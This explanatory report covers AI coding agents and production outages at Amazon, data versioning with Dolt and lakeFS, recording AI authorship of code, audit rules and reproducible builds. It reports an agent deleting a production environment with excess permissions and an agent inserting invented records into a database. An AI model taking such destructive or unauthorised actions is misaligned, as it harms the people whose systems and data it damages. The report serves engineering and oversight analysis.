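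The March dispute was similar. Amazon's statement that no AI-written code was involved covers only who wrote the changes. The briefing's phrase, "Gen-AI assisted changes", could also include changes an engineer made by hand after asking a chatbot for advice. Amazon's reply doesn't show that the phrase was wrong, although one incident would hardly justify calling it a trend. The briefing reportedly traced the trend back to the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's reply covers only the recent outages. For the March 5 outage, only the question about the missing check can be answered from the public record.

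### Could any tool or person have caused the Cost Explorer outage?

Amazon argues that the same thing "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". It is right that this is possible, because if a role allows someone to delete an environment, AWS will carry out the request whether it comes from an engineer, a script or an agent. People and ordinary programs have made such mistakes, as in GitLab's 2017 outage and Amazon's own outage in October 2025.

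Amazon should therefore narrow the role and require a second approval, whoever is acting. Banning Kiro from production would have left the same role open to the next faulty script. Amazon did add mandatory peer review for production access. Peer review is also a normal remedy for human mistakes, so The Decoder's objection that it fits awkwardly with the claim of user error is weak.

Agents may still need restrictions of their own, because an agent that inherits an engineer's permissions also gets the ones the engineer has never used or doesn't know about. According to AWS, this engineer believed their permissions were narrower than they were. A person who thinks they can't delete an environment is unlikely to try, so the excess permission might have done no harm for years. An agent may send the command anyway, and the command would work. Whether this happened in December depends on what the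 engineer saw and approved. Giving agents a separate, narrower role would reduce the risk either way.

Amazon's argument also doesn't address how often such mistakes happen. The chance of an accidental deletion depends on how often someone has the permission, how often they misuse it, and how often nobody stops them, but the argument covers only the permission. Amazon also told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no counts, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly it checked.

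Counting outages that involve AI would not settle this either. Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes in a month, 8,000 of them with AI, and has 40 outages:

| Outages after AI-assisted changes | Outages after other changes | Failure rate with AI | Failure rate without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 36 | 4 | 0.45% | 0.2% |

In the top row, AI is involved in four-fifths of the outages and makes no difference to the failure rate. In the bottom row, AI-assisted changes fail more than twice as often, yet only four more outages involve AI. Comparing failure rates would be fair only if engineers used AI for work similar to what they did without it.

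The share of changes made with AI at Amazon was probably large and rising. Engadget reports that the company's leadership had set a goal of 80 percent weekly use for Kiro. AWS chief executive Matt Garman said in a mid-2026 interview for Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns* that most of Amazon's engineers no longer spend their time writing code. He added that teams using AI heavily now spend more time "babysitting deployments", because the deployment systems haven't caught up. If so, outages could become more common even if each change is as safe as before, because engineers are putting more changes through the same checks. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that in November, Amazon revised its engineering guidelines to stress results for customers over how much AI engineers use.

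### The limits of public incident reports

Public databases of AI incidents can make this evidence look firmer than it is. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) hedges its description of the Cost Explorer outage with "reportedly" and "allegedly" throughout, and includes Amazon's denial. But an automatic classifier listed the main cause as "AI", and the entry names Cost Explorer, a tool for viewing bills, as one of the implicated AI systems. Three of its five sources are news articles that retell the Financial Times report, and the other two are Amazon's rebuttal and a blog post, so they are not five independent confirmations.

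The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an entry in an automated incident monitor, attributes the retail outages to inadequate review of AI-generated code. The entry is dated March 10, the day before Amazon denied that any such code was involved. Counting entries like this one is a poor way to measure how often AI causes outages, because they reflect press coverage, which is heavier when AI is in the story. Newspapers rarely report small outages that don't involve AI, and they probably wouldn't have reported the Cost Explorer outage if no one had linked it to AI.

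### Which records would decide the dispute

Amazon has better evidence than anyone has published. Its internal review of the December outage exists, but TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the company never released it. The most useful records would be these:

- **Kiro's session log** would show what it proposed, whether it asked for permission, and what the engineer saw and answered.
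- **AWS's log of requests** would show when the deletion ran and under which role. The role's history would show who had made it too broad, and when.
- **Q's answer and the wiki page** would show whether the tool repeated an outdated instruction or invented a new one.
- **The code history and deployment record for March 5** would show who deployed the change and how it got past the approval process. Records of authorship could show whether a model wrote any of it, if Amazon kept them.
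- **Both versions of the briefing**, with the incidents behind the phrase "Gen-AI assisted changes", would show whether the deleted line was accurate.

These records could fill most of the gaps in the table above. To test the claim about frequency, Amazon would also have to publish how many changes its engineers made with and without AI, how risky those changes were, and how many of each kind failed.

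## Dolt and lakeFS: version control for data

Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane all recovered by restoring an earlier copy of a whole database. When an agent has mixed wrong values with good ones, as with the invented people in Lemkin's database, a team would rather see which values the agent changed and undo only those.

Dolt and lakeFS provide version control for different kinds of data. Dolt is a database with Git-style commits, branches and merges, built to replace MySQL, a widely used database. A sister product, Doltgres, is built to replace Postgres. lakeFS adds commits and branches to large collections of files in cloud storage, such as the data a company keeps for analysis.

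### How Dolt compares two versions of a table

Each row in a table usually has a primary key, a value such as a customer number that identifies it. DoltHub's *Prolly Trees*, from the company that makes Dolt, explains how Dolt turns the rows into a tree:

1. Dolt sorts the rows by key and cuts the list into chunks of about 4 kilobytes.
2. It computes a hash of each chunk's contents and stores the chunk under that hash.
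3. It makes a much shorter list, with one entry per chunk giving the chunk's highest key and its hash, and cuts and hashes this list in the same way.
4. It repeats this until only one chunk is left. The hash of that chunk identifies the whole table.

Dolt uses a chunk's size and a hash of the key at that point to decide where to end the chunk. Because the cuts depend on the keys, a new row normally changes only the chunk it lands in. If Dolt instead cut after every hundredth row, a new row at the top would push one row out of each chunk into the next, and every chunk's hash would change.

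Suppose a table has a million rows and every chunk holds 100 entries. The tree then has 10,000 chunks of rows, 100 chunks above them and one at the top. When someone changes the price in one row, Dolt writes three new chunks, one at each level, and the two versions share the other 10,098. To compare the versions, Dolt reads both top chunks, skips the 99 entries whose hashes match, and follows the one that differs down to the changed row. It reads six chunks in all, whereas a row-by-row comparison would read 20,000.

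The work a comparison takes therefore depends mainly on how much changed and hardly at all on the size of the table. It also depends on where the changes are. In this table, 1,000 adjacent changed rows fill about ten chunks, but scattered rows could be in 1,000 different chunks.

### Merging cell by cell

To merge two branches, Dolt finds their last common version, matches rows by primary key and compares each cell, meaning one column of one row. The outcomes for a cell that held 10 in the common version are:

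| Main branch | Agent's branch | Merged value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 12 |
| 11 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 11 | 12 | Conflict |

DoltHub's *Cell-level Three-way Merge in Dolt* (2020) gives an example in which one side of a merge changes a row's population and the other changes its capital. The merged row has both changes. If the row were a line in a text file, Git would report a conflict.

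The merge in the third line of the table can give the wrong result. Suppose the cell is a stock count of 10, and each branch records the sale of three items. Both branches now hold 7, so Dolt merges them without a conflict, although only four items are left. The merge would have been right if the cell had held a price that two people had corrected to the same value, but the values alone don't distinguish the two cases.

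When merging branches, Dolt checks the rules defined in the database. According to DoltHub's *Conflicts*, nobody can commit a merge that leaves an order belonging to a customer who no longer exists. But many rules exist only in the program's code, so Dolt can't check them. If two agents on separate branches book the same van for overlapping dates, each adds a new row with its own key, and Dolt merges the branches without reporting a conflict.

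### Reverting 1,000 wrong prices after 50 corrections

A shop asks an agent to halve the prices of 1,000 discontinued products. The agent picks the wrong 1,000 and records the change as one commit. By the next afternoon, 2,000 orders have come in and staff have corrected 50 of the prices by hand. Because the supplier has raised its charges, staff set those 50 to new prices instead of restoring the old ones.

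Restoring the previous day's copy brings back all 1,000 old prices, but it loses the 50 corrections and the 2,000 orders. Dolt can revert just the agent's commit, using the same three-way comparison as for a merge. This is how it treats two of the products:

| | Just after the agent's commit | Now | Before the agent's commit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 950 | $20 | $20 | $40 | $40 |
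| One of the 50 | $20 | $44 | $40 | Conflict |

Dolt restores the old price in the 950 rows that nobody has changed since the agent did, and it reports 50 conflicts. The 2,000 orders stay in place. If staff had restored some of the original prices themselves, there would be fewer conflicts, because the current and earlier values would match.

Until recently, Dolt abandoned a revert if it met conflicts, so the 50 corrections would have blocked the whole operation. DoltHub's *Revert Now Supports Conflict Resolution* (2026) announced in April that Dolt now lists the conflicts for someone to settle. The user has to turn off automatic committing first. Dolt's initial message can mislead because it counts tables with conflicts rather than rows. Here it would show 1, and a second query would return the 50 rows.

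The shop can settle all 50 at once by keeping the current values, since staff have already worked out the right prices. Sometimes, though, neither the current value nor the old one is right. In DoltHub's own example, a restaurant employee mistakenly cuts the price of beer from $8 to $6, and the manager, who hasn't noticed, then adds a dollar to cover higher costs. The current price is $7, but the right price is $9, the old price plus the manager's dollar. One short command can apply this formula to every conflicting row, but someone who knows the reason for the later change has to choose the formula.

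A selective revert also needs commits that separate the agent's work from everyone else's. Saving a value to the database doesn't by itself create a Dolt commit. If the shop committed once a day, the halved prices and the corrections could be in the same commit, and nobody could revert one without the other. The revert also doesn't change the orders of customers who bought at half price. Those are in another table, at the prices the customers paid, and the shop has to decide what to do about them.

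### How lakeFS branches and merges files

Like Replit's storage, lakeFS is copy-on-write, but it works with whole files and saves each new version at a new random address in cloud storage. A commit lists the address of each file at the time of the commit. As in Git, a branch points to a commit, but in lakeFS it also includes uncommitted changes. Creating a branch copies no data, however large the collection is.

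The list can be very long, since some collections have hundreds of millions of files. lakeFS splits it into ranges of neighbouring file names, identifies each range by a hash, and keeps a short master list of the ranges. A commit that changes one file needs one new range and a new master list. lakeFS estimates from two partner companies' storage records that, at 20 commits a day, a commit would reuse at least 99 percent of the previous commit's ranges.

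When an agent's branch is ready, lakeFS computes the merged list of files, saves it as a new commit, and then points the main branch at that commit. Readers of the main branch see the old files until the pointer moves and the new ones afterwards, never a mixture. To handle simultaneous commits, lakeFS records the branch's state at the start and moves the pointer only if that state is unchanged at the end. If it has changed, the commit fails and its author has to try again.

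lakeFS uses the same three-way rules as Dolt but applies them to complete files. If the shop kept its prices in a single file, the agent's version, the corrected version and the original would be three different files. lakeFS could keep any one of them but could not combine the 950 old prices with the 50 corrections. When a merge has several conflicts, the automatic options also settle all of them in favour of the same branch. lakeFS therefore fits data that programs regenerate a file at a time better than tables that people edit by hand.

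### Letting an agent work on a branch

Branches allow something like a pull request for data. The agent can write only to its own branch, a test or a person inspects the differences, and merging makes the changes live. A database transaction, which groups several changes so that all or none take effect, also hides unfinished work. But DoltHub (2025) points out that the longer a transaction stays open, the more likely it is to clash with other users' changes. An agent may work for many minutes before a person even starts the review, and a branch can stay open for days if the review has to wait.

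Bauplan Labs, which sells a lakehouse designed for agents, gives the most detailed account of this arrangement in use. A lakehouse keeps analysis tables as files in cloud storage, with a catalogue of which files make up each table. Companies have rarely let agents work on lakehouses, and *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco, 2025) names trust and governance as the main obstacles.

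*GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Bauplan's system, in which each commit records the version of every table in the lakehouse. Suppose a nightly program updates a table of orders, then one of daily totals, then a monthly report. If it crashes after updating the orders, readers of an ordinary lakehouse see new orders beside old totals. Bauplan's system runs the program on a temporary branch and merges the branch only if every step succeeds, so readers see either three new tables or three old ones. If a step fails, the branch stays open so that engineers can inspect the half-finished tables to find the fault.

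That leftover branch is a weakness. Sheng and colleagues wrote a simplified model of GitLake and used a program called Alloy to search for sequences of permitted steps that end badly. Alloy found one in which a run fails halfway, a second agent starts its own branch from the leftovers, and somebody later merges that branch into main. Main then has the mixture that the design was meant to prevent. Forbidding branches of branches would prevent this, but agents could use them to resume a failed job without starting again, and the researchers left the question open. Until they settle it, a reviewer has to check where a branch started as well as what it changed.

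In Bauplan's records, hundreds of thousands of branches were created each week, 95 percent of them in about 80 milliseconds or less. Only about ten in 100,000 merge attempts had a conflict. Sheng and colleagues explain that programs generate these tables, so a conflict arises only when two people or agents change the same code at once. Having so few conflicts makes merging convenient, but the conflict rate does not measure how many merges put wrong data into production, because wrong data can merge without a conflict.

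At that rate, no team could read every change. Sheng and colleagues expect verification to become the bottleneck, and they have experimented with letting users query several unmerged branches together for a partial answer. Automated checks can do some of this work. According to an older description of the project, lakeFS can run tests before a merge to keep bad data out of production. A rule that no price in the shop may fall by more than 30 percent without a person's approval would have caught the agent's mistake, and anyone could write it in a few minutes.

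DoltHub argues that approval improves quality because whoever approves a change takes the blame if it goes wrong. This may encourage care, but Grigorev had every reason to be careful and still relied on one sentence to approve a command. A list of the changed rows gives a reviewer much more information, if the reviewer opens it.

### Costs in speed and storage

Dolt has become much faster. On sysbench, a standard set of simple database queries, it was originally about 10 times slower than MySQL for reads and 20 times slower for writes. DoltHub's *Dolt 2.0* (2026) reports that it is now 8 percent faster than MySQL overall. Dolt is still slower on TPC-C, which simulates a wholesale company's orders and stock and which DoltHub's *How TPC-C Works* (2026) calls arguably more important to the average user. DoltHub measured 52 transactions a second for Dolt and 93.5 for MySQL on that benchmark.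 The Postgres version of Dolt is further behind. In DoltHub's tests, its reads take 6.3 times as long as Postgres's on average.

Agents may need far more branches than people do. In *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) expect agents to become the main users of databases and to try very many approaches to each task. In *BranchBench*, Ang, Durand and colleagues (2026) tested current databases on five simulated workloads in which each attempt gets its own branch. No system finished all five within two hours. In a planning task with 1,000 steps, Neon, Replit's former supplier, completed 33 steps before reaching its limit of 20 live branches, and Doltgres completed 170 before time ran out. Neon was up to 1,500 times slower than Doltgres at switching branches, but some reads took up to 4,000 times as long on Doltgres as on Neon.

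Ang and colleagues blame the slow reads on the tree, which they say takes longer to search as branches and changes accumulate. The evidence for this is weak. In their own test with one active branch, adding more branches did not slow reads down. When DoltHub repeated two of the slow queries for *BranchBench Performance Update* (2026), it found ordinary defects:

| Query | Postgres | Doltgres before | Doltgres after repairs |
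|---|---|---|---|
| Read 100 neighbouring rows | 1.5 ms | 1,032 ms | 1.6 ms |
| Combine two tables and add up the costs | 215 ms | 44,473 ms | 3,983 ms |

Doltgres had been reading all 150,000 rows of a table to find 100. The second query is still about 18 times slower than on Postgres, partly because Postgres splits such work across several processors and Doltgres doesn't. A team with a few agents and a person approving each merge would not come near these limits. The researchers at Columbia University's DAP Lab (2026) say that today's production workloads do not yet fully stress such databases.

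Storage is a more permanent problem, because Dolt keeps every version of every row. Even a one-character edit adds a 4-kilobyte chunk at each level of the tree. Dolt also writes temporary data that it must later delete. DoltHub's *How to Make Dolt Work at Scale* (2024) describes a 650-gigabyte copy of Wikipedia that produced about 500 gigabytes of data a week, of which only 10 to 20 were worth keeping. Dolt 2.0 deletes the temporary data automatically and compresses the rest, which saves 30 to 50 percent.

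### History that someone can delete, and history that someone must delete

DoltHub's *VERSION CONTROLLED DATABASE*, a page aimed at companies that use agents, says that every write by an agent becomes a commit and that "The history is permanent." But someone with enough permission can delete history. Dolt's reset command moves a branch back to an earlier commit and can discard the later ones, as DoltHub's article on reverting mentions, and lakeFS can remove old files in a cleanup. The history is also on the same disk as the current data unless someone copies it elsewhere, so it is no substitute for a backup. If PocketOS had used Dolt, the agent's request would have deleted both the data and its history.

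The law sometimes requires companies to delete history instead of keeping it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask a company to erase their personal data, and the company generally has a month to respond. It can refuse in some cases, for instance when another law requires it to keep the records, but not just because it wants a complete version history.

Suppose Mary Ann Lee, the customer from the earlier example, asks the shop to erase her details. Deleting her row removes it from the current version, but her name is still in every earlier commit since she signed up, and reverting the deletion would bring it back. To erase it completely, the shop has to rewrite all those commits without her row and clear the old chunks from the disk, on every branch and copy. The rewritten commits get new hashes, so audit records that refer to the old hashes no longer match any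 commit. In lakeFS, the shop would have to replace and then remove every stored version of every file that contains her name.

Planning for this from the start is easier. The shop could keep names and addresses in an ordinary database and use only customer numbers in the versioned tables. It could then erase her details in one place, but could no longer selectively revert changes to them. Or it could encrypt each customer's details with a separate key, stored outside the history, and destroy the key on request. The old commits would stay intact, but her details in them would be unreadable, provided no copy of the key survives in a backup. Encryption would make reviewers' daily work harder, because comparing two encrypted names shows that something changed but not what.

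## Commit labels and session records: showing who or what wrote a change

Git and Dolt both store an author's name with every commit, but the name is only text. Git takes it from a setting on the computer that makes the commit, and anyone can change that setting or enter a different name for a single commit. When an agent commits from a developer's laptop, the author field normally contains the developer's name. So a commit history alone could not have shown whether AI wrote any of the code behind Amazon's outages.

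A cryptographic signature proves more than a commit label. The signing program computes it from the commit's contents and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this secret key produced the signature and that the commit hasn't changed since. But developers often leave their key unlocked while they work, so an agent on the same laptop can sign with it. A valid signature therefore makes it unlikely that a stranger signed the commit, but it doesn't show whether the developer or the agent wrote the code.

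### Labels, accounts and line records

Teams can record an agent's part in a change in the commit message, through the account that makes the change, or line by line.

Labels are the simplest way to show who or what wrote a change. By default, Claude Code ends its commit messages with a "Co-Authored-By" line naming Claude and adds "Generated with Claude Code" to the pull requests it writes. The commit label is copied along with the commit, but a developer can delete it or turn it off. It also covers the whole commit, however much of it a person wrote. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 567 pull requests found by searching for "Generated with Claude Code". Of those that were merged, 45.1 percent had needed further changes first, and the label doesn't show which lines came from those changes. The study compared them with unlabelled pull requests by the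 same people, who may have used Claude Code for some of those too.

A separate account is harder to fake, because whoever uses it has to log in. A company can also give the account fewer permissions than its engineers have. According to Farrag, Copilot, Devin and Google Jules open pull requests from their own accounts, while Claude Code, Codex and usually Cursor use the developer's. The second group received 53 percent of the study's review comments on agents' pull requests. But an agent's account hides the person who gave the instruction. Farrag had to identify that person from clues such as the pull request's assignees or a "Requested by" line in its description.

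Line-level records are the most detailed. Cursor's *Agent Trace* is a proposed format that labels each range of lines with a contributor type: human, AI, mixed or unknown. Morph's *Agent Trace*, a software vendor's guide to the format, adds that a record can name the model, link to the conversation that produced the code, and include a hash of the lines so that tools can recognise them after they move to another file. The hash function, Murmur3, is fast but not designed to resist deliberate tampering, so it can't prove that a record is genuine.

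Cursor published version 0.1.0 of the format as a request for comments in January 2026, according to Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu*. Cognition, the company behind Devin, lists Cloudflare, Vercel, Google Jules and Git AI among the format's supporters in *Agent Trace* (2026). In April, Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) reported early interest from teams and rated the format "Assess", which the consultancy uses to mean worth exploring.

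Agent Trace lets each tool choose where to store its records, so two tools can follow the format and still be unable to find each other's records. One such tool, *agent-trace CLI*, keeps records on the developer's machine and shares them through Git notes, which attach text to a commit without changing it. Git AI, an open-source tool, also uses notes. Agents report their edits to Git AI as they make them, so it doesn't have to infer from the code's style which code an AI wrote. But Git doesn't copy notes to other machines unless someone sets this up, so a new colleague's copy of the repository may have none.

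A link to the conversation helps only while the conversation exists and the reader is allowed to open it. Birkholz and Heldt (2026), in *draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations*, propose a standard record of the session. It would include messages, tool calls, reasoning and other events, and would be linked to a record of the code the session produced. In the shop example, such a record would have shown immediately that the agent updated the basket library because of a warning in the tests.

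### Following one line

Suppose the shop asks an agent to repair the parcel labels. The agent writes this line of Python, which takes the last word of the customer's name as the surname:

```python
surname = full_name.split(" ")[-1]
```

A developer notices that a name typed with a space at the end gives an empty surname, and changes the right-hand side to `full_name.split()[-1]`. The team then uses a squash merge, which combines the branch's commits into a single new one. A week later, a colleague reindents the whole program with a formatting tool.

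Engineers usually trace a line's origin with `git blame`, which shows the last commit that changed it. Here, that commit belongs to the colleague who ran the formatting tool. An engineer who knows the command well can make it ignore whitespace changes, and it then shows the squash commit.

| Method | After the squash merge | After the reformatting |
|---|---|---|
| Label in the message | Covers the whole combined change, if nobody removed it while editing the message | Shows that an agent contributed to the change, once the engineer has looked past the formatting commit |
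| Agent's own account | On GitHub, the new commit's main author is normally whoever opened the pull request, here the agent | Suggests that the agent wrote the line, and may not show the developer's edit |
| Line-level record | Lists the line as mixed, but belongs to a commit outside the main history unless a tool copies it | Still gives the model and the conversation, if a tool has updated the hash and line numbers |

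Only the line-level record can still connect this line to a model and a conversation, but it is also the easiest to lose. Git AI is designed to preserve its records when someone combines or rewrites commits. However, merges made on GitHub's website run on GitHub's servers, so the team has to run Git AI there as an automated job.

Even the complete record contains only the label "mixed" for the line. An engineer has to compare the original commits to see that the agent chose the rule and the developer fixed the space. GitHub normally keeps these commits with the pull request, so a team can often reconstruct the history of one faulty line by hand, but doing so for a thousand lines is impractical.

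### How often people declare AI use

The project behind the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, has tested labels with thousands of contributors. In early 2026 it began asking them in its documentation to add an `Assisted-by` line naming the AI tool and model version. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports a count by the news site LWN, which found the label on 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in kernel 7.3, about 10 percent. One senior developer guessed that roughly 90 percent of contributors now use language models. He was guessing about people, not changes, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But even if AI had helped with only half of the changes, four out of five AI-assisted changes would have had no label.

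Some contributors had never read the rule, while others feared a backlash. Corbet (2026), who looks after the kernel's documentation, wrote in July that at least one maintainer removed the labels before accepting changes. That month, developers proposed shortening the label to `Assisted-by: LLM`, partly because they disliked giving AI companies free advertising. By September, *AI Coding Assistants* in the Linux kernel documentation included the shorter label.

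On October 8, the kernel's leading maintainers agreed to drop the label. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) noted on October 16 that the change was not yet final, but the published Linux kernel documentation no longer has a section on attribution. It still forbids agents to add the `Signed-off-by` line, which certifies the contributor's right to submit the code. Only a person can certify this, and that person takes full responsibility for the contribution.

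Maintainers still want to know how a change was made, and suggested putting this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of changes. The email stays in the mailing list's archive but is not part of the Git history, so someone investigating a faulty line has to find the old message. LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) complains that nobody will easily be able to tell whether AI-generated code introduced a defect. That is true, but labels on 10 percent of changes wouldn't have solved the problem, because an unlabelled change could still have been written by a person or an AI.

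Most projects have no policy on AI. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories, in which 118 had such a policy and 51 percent of those policies, or about 60, required disclosure. The paper also cites research that found more disclosure in projects with explicit policies, though those projects may have had more careful contributors to begin with.

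### Can a detector find the rest?

In a July thread with Stoakes (2026), kernel maintainers doubted that anyone could enforce the rule, because nobody can prove undeclared AI use. Research on detectors gives them some support. In *An Empirical Study on Automatically Detecting AI-Generated Source Code*, Suh and colleagues (2025) found that existing detectors performed poorly and did not generalise well. Their own best model reached an F1 score of 82.55 out of 100, a measure that combines the share of AI-written code a detector finds with the share of the code it flags that is actually AI-written.

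On a test with equal amounts of human and AI code, a detector that finds 83 percent of the AI code and wrongly flags 17 percent of the human code would score about that. The table shows what it would do with 1,000 unlabelled changes:

| AI-written changes among the 1,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 166 | 136 | 34 |
| 800 | 664 | 34 | 136 |

In the first row, nearly half of the accusations are wrong. In the second, only about one in 20 is wrong, but a project could rely on that figure only if it already knew that most of its changes were AI-written. In both rows, one in six of the people who wrote their code unaided is falsely accused.

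The study tested older models, and results may differ for code from current ones. Even a better detector would have trouble with the surname line, because many programmers would write the same thing and the line is short, with only 24 characters after the equals sign in the agent's version and fewer after the developer's edit. A detector could help estimate the share of AI-written code across thousands of files, where errors can be measured and corrected for, but it is poor evidence about one change. It also can't identify the instruction or session that produced the change, and it can't reliably identify the model.

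### Why the record should include the tool's version

Corbet recalled two reasons for naming the model in the kernel's label. Developers could find the affected commits if a court ruling made one model's output a copyright problem, or if a model turned out to be prone to a particular kind of security flaw. He would not guess whether the label would ever prove useful for either purpose.

Anthropic's postmortem of April 23, 2026, suggests that the second reason is sound but that the model's name is not enough. Users had complained for weeks that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model:

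| Change | In effect |
|---|---|
| A lower default setting for how much the model reasons | March 4 to April 7 |
| A bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning after a user resumed an idle session | March 26 to April 10 |
| An instruction to write shorter answers, which also made the code worse | April 16 to April 20 |

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. A label with only the model's name would have been the same on April 1, when two of the changes were in effect, and on April 12, when none was. The kernel's original label had this gap because it included the tool's name and the model's version but not the tool's version.

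A more useful record would include the model, the tool version and the main settings, such as the reasoning level. A company could then list every change its agents made while the bug was active and test those first. Agent Trace allows such tool-specific data. Some details may have to stay private. Theodore Ts'o, a kernel developer quoted by Carvalho Chehab (2026), objected to requiring model names because some contributors use unreleased models whose names aren't public. A company can easily avoid this problem by keeping the record internal.

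Even a full record can miss changes that a provider makes on its own servers without a new version number. Recording the time of the session helps, because engineers can compare it with dates the provider publishes later.

### What auditors require

An auditor usually wants to see that a company followed its own procedure for each change, and two widely used sets of rules specify what that procedure must contain. Article 17 of EU Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 covers changes to the systems of banks, insurers and other financial companies. Requirement 6.5 of PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, covers changes at companies that handle card data.

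| | Article 17 | PCI DSS 6.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Purpose, scope, timeline and expected outcome | Reason, description and effect on security |
| Testing | Controlled testing and a check of the security requirements | Tests that the change does not harm security |
| Approval | Independent of those who request and implement the change | Documented, by authorised parties |
| Going back | Procedures and responsibilities for aborting or recovering | Procedures for returning to a secure state |

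Neither text requires companies to say whether AI wrote a change. An agent can do most of the paperwork, and it may describe a small change more thoroughly than a busy engineer would. But if one agent writes, approves and deploys a change, nobody independent has approved it, which fails Article 17 on any ordinary reading. PCI DSS also requires companies to separate roles between production and other environments so that only reviewed and approved changes go live. Small teams can use other controls to reach the same goal, but those controls must still provide accountability, and an agent that checks its own work doesn't provide it.

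It is less clear whether a second agent can be the approver. Article 17 refers to independent "functions" and doesn't require each to be a person. But if both agents run on the same model, they may overlook the same mistake, and if one developer writes the instructions for both, that developer controls the approval. A company would have a better case if another department controlled the reviewing agent and the author's team couldn't change its rules.

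People can also approve a narrow class of changes in advance, such as corrections to the text of a help page, and let software check that each change belongs to that class. The automatic merging at Shopify and Amplitude mentioned earlier resembles this. Whether it satisfies either rule depends on who set the limits and how an auditor judges them. In an emergency, Article 17 allows a company to assess and approve a change after making it, so an agent could repair an outage at night if someone independent reviewed the repair in the morning.

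Checking that a change's author and approver are different can be misleading when agents have their own accounts. Suppose a developer tells an agent to change the checkout page, the agent opens the pull request from its own account, and the same developer approves it. The record shows an author and a different approver, but the same person requested and approved the change. An auditor can see this only if the record also names whoever gave the instruction.

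### If the person who merges is responsible, why record the author?

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argues that contributors' understanding of their code matters more than the tools they used. When another developer asked for clear expectations about AI, he replied sarcastically that compilers should be forbidden too. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 software practitioners, who also cared less about whether AI had written a change than about whether someone had tested it, could explain it and would maintain it after the merge.

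This argument is convincing about who is responsible. A developer who merges a faulty change shouldn't be able to blame the agent, and a label could encourage that. The comparison with compilers is weaker, because a project keeps its source code and a compiler normally translates it the same way each time. An agent's instruction is often not kept, and running it again can produce different code.

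Knowing who is responsible for a change also doesn't help engineers find related faults. If a version of an agent has been writing insecure login code for two weeks, the names of the 30 people who merged its work don't show which of their changes to check. The record can help reviewers before a merge, too. In July, the senior kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026) wanted to keep the label because he reviews a change differently if AI helped to write it, although he later supported removing it.

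The strongest argument against the kernel's label, that few people used it, applies less to a company. Kernel contributors choose their own tools and can't be checked, but a company can configure its agents to write the record automatically and refuse to deploy an agent's change that lacks one. An employee could still paste in code from a private chatbot, but the record would cover most of the work, including changes that the company merges automatically. No person decides to merge those changes, so the company has to name someone who answers for the rule that allows them.

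## Debian and SLSA: linking a running program to its source code

Authorship labels and session records describe source code, but a server often runs a program built from that code. The build compiles the source and packages the result with libraries from outside projects. Reviewers read the source but rarely the built program, and the program alone doesn't show which commit it came from.

Intruders at the software company SolarWinds exploited this gap in 2020. They tampered with the build of its network-management program, so the company signed and shipped updates containing code that was not in its repository. *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* (Cannon, 2026) cites the case as a reason for outsiders to rebuild the packages on PyPI, the main site for Python libraries.

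A running program can also differ from its committed source code by accident. An agent that deploys straight from a developer's folder may include edits that nobody has committed. The live program then matches no commit, and an engineer who reverts the latest commit may undo the wrong change.

A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, build environment and instructions can recreate the finished file bit for bit. This definition comes from *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026), a talk about Debian, a free operating system that many servers run. Most builds need some work to be reproducible.

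### Why two builds of one commit differ

Suppose the shop from the earlier example keeps its label program in a separate repository. On Monday its build server turns commit `7f3a` into a file called `labels.zip`. On Tuesday an outside auditor builds the same commit on her own computer. She computes the hash of her file and gets a number starting with `c09a`, while the hash of the shop's file starts with `41d7`. Nobody has tampered with anything. The two builds differ in four ways:

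| Difference | Shop | Auditor | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | "Built Monday 10:00" | "Built Tuesday 15:30" | Use the time of the commit in both |
| File order | `print` before `address` | `address` before `print` | Sort the names before packing |
| Build path | `/srv/build` | `/home/auditor` | Use the same folder, or have the compiler replace the path |
| Barcode library | Version 2.3.0 | Version 2.3.1, released overnight | Pin the exact version and its hash |

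Timestamps are the most common problem. Levsen's slide of typical causes lists them six times before build paths. Many build tools now read the variable `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` and insert the time it contains instead of the current time. File order also varies, because a disk can list the files in a folder in any order. Developers can look for this fault with disorderfs, a tool that shuffles the order.

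The library differs because the shop's settings allowed "2.3 or later". Pinning means writing down one exact version of every library, including the libraries that those libraries need. Adding hashes protects against a website that serves a different file under the same version number. Engineers should test that the installer checks the hashes. According to *This Week in Package Management* (Nesbitt, 2026), the Python installer uv only recently began enforcing the setting that requires hashes when it appears in a constraints file (a list of permitted versions), so some installations that used to succeed can now fail.

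If the auditor fixes only the first three differences, the hashes still look unrelated, because a hash doesn't measure how similar two files are. A tool called diffoscope can unpack both files and show her that only the barcode library still differs. Once she uses version 2.3.0 too, both hashes start with `9e52`.

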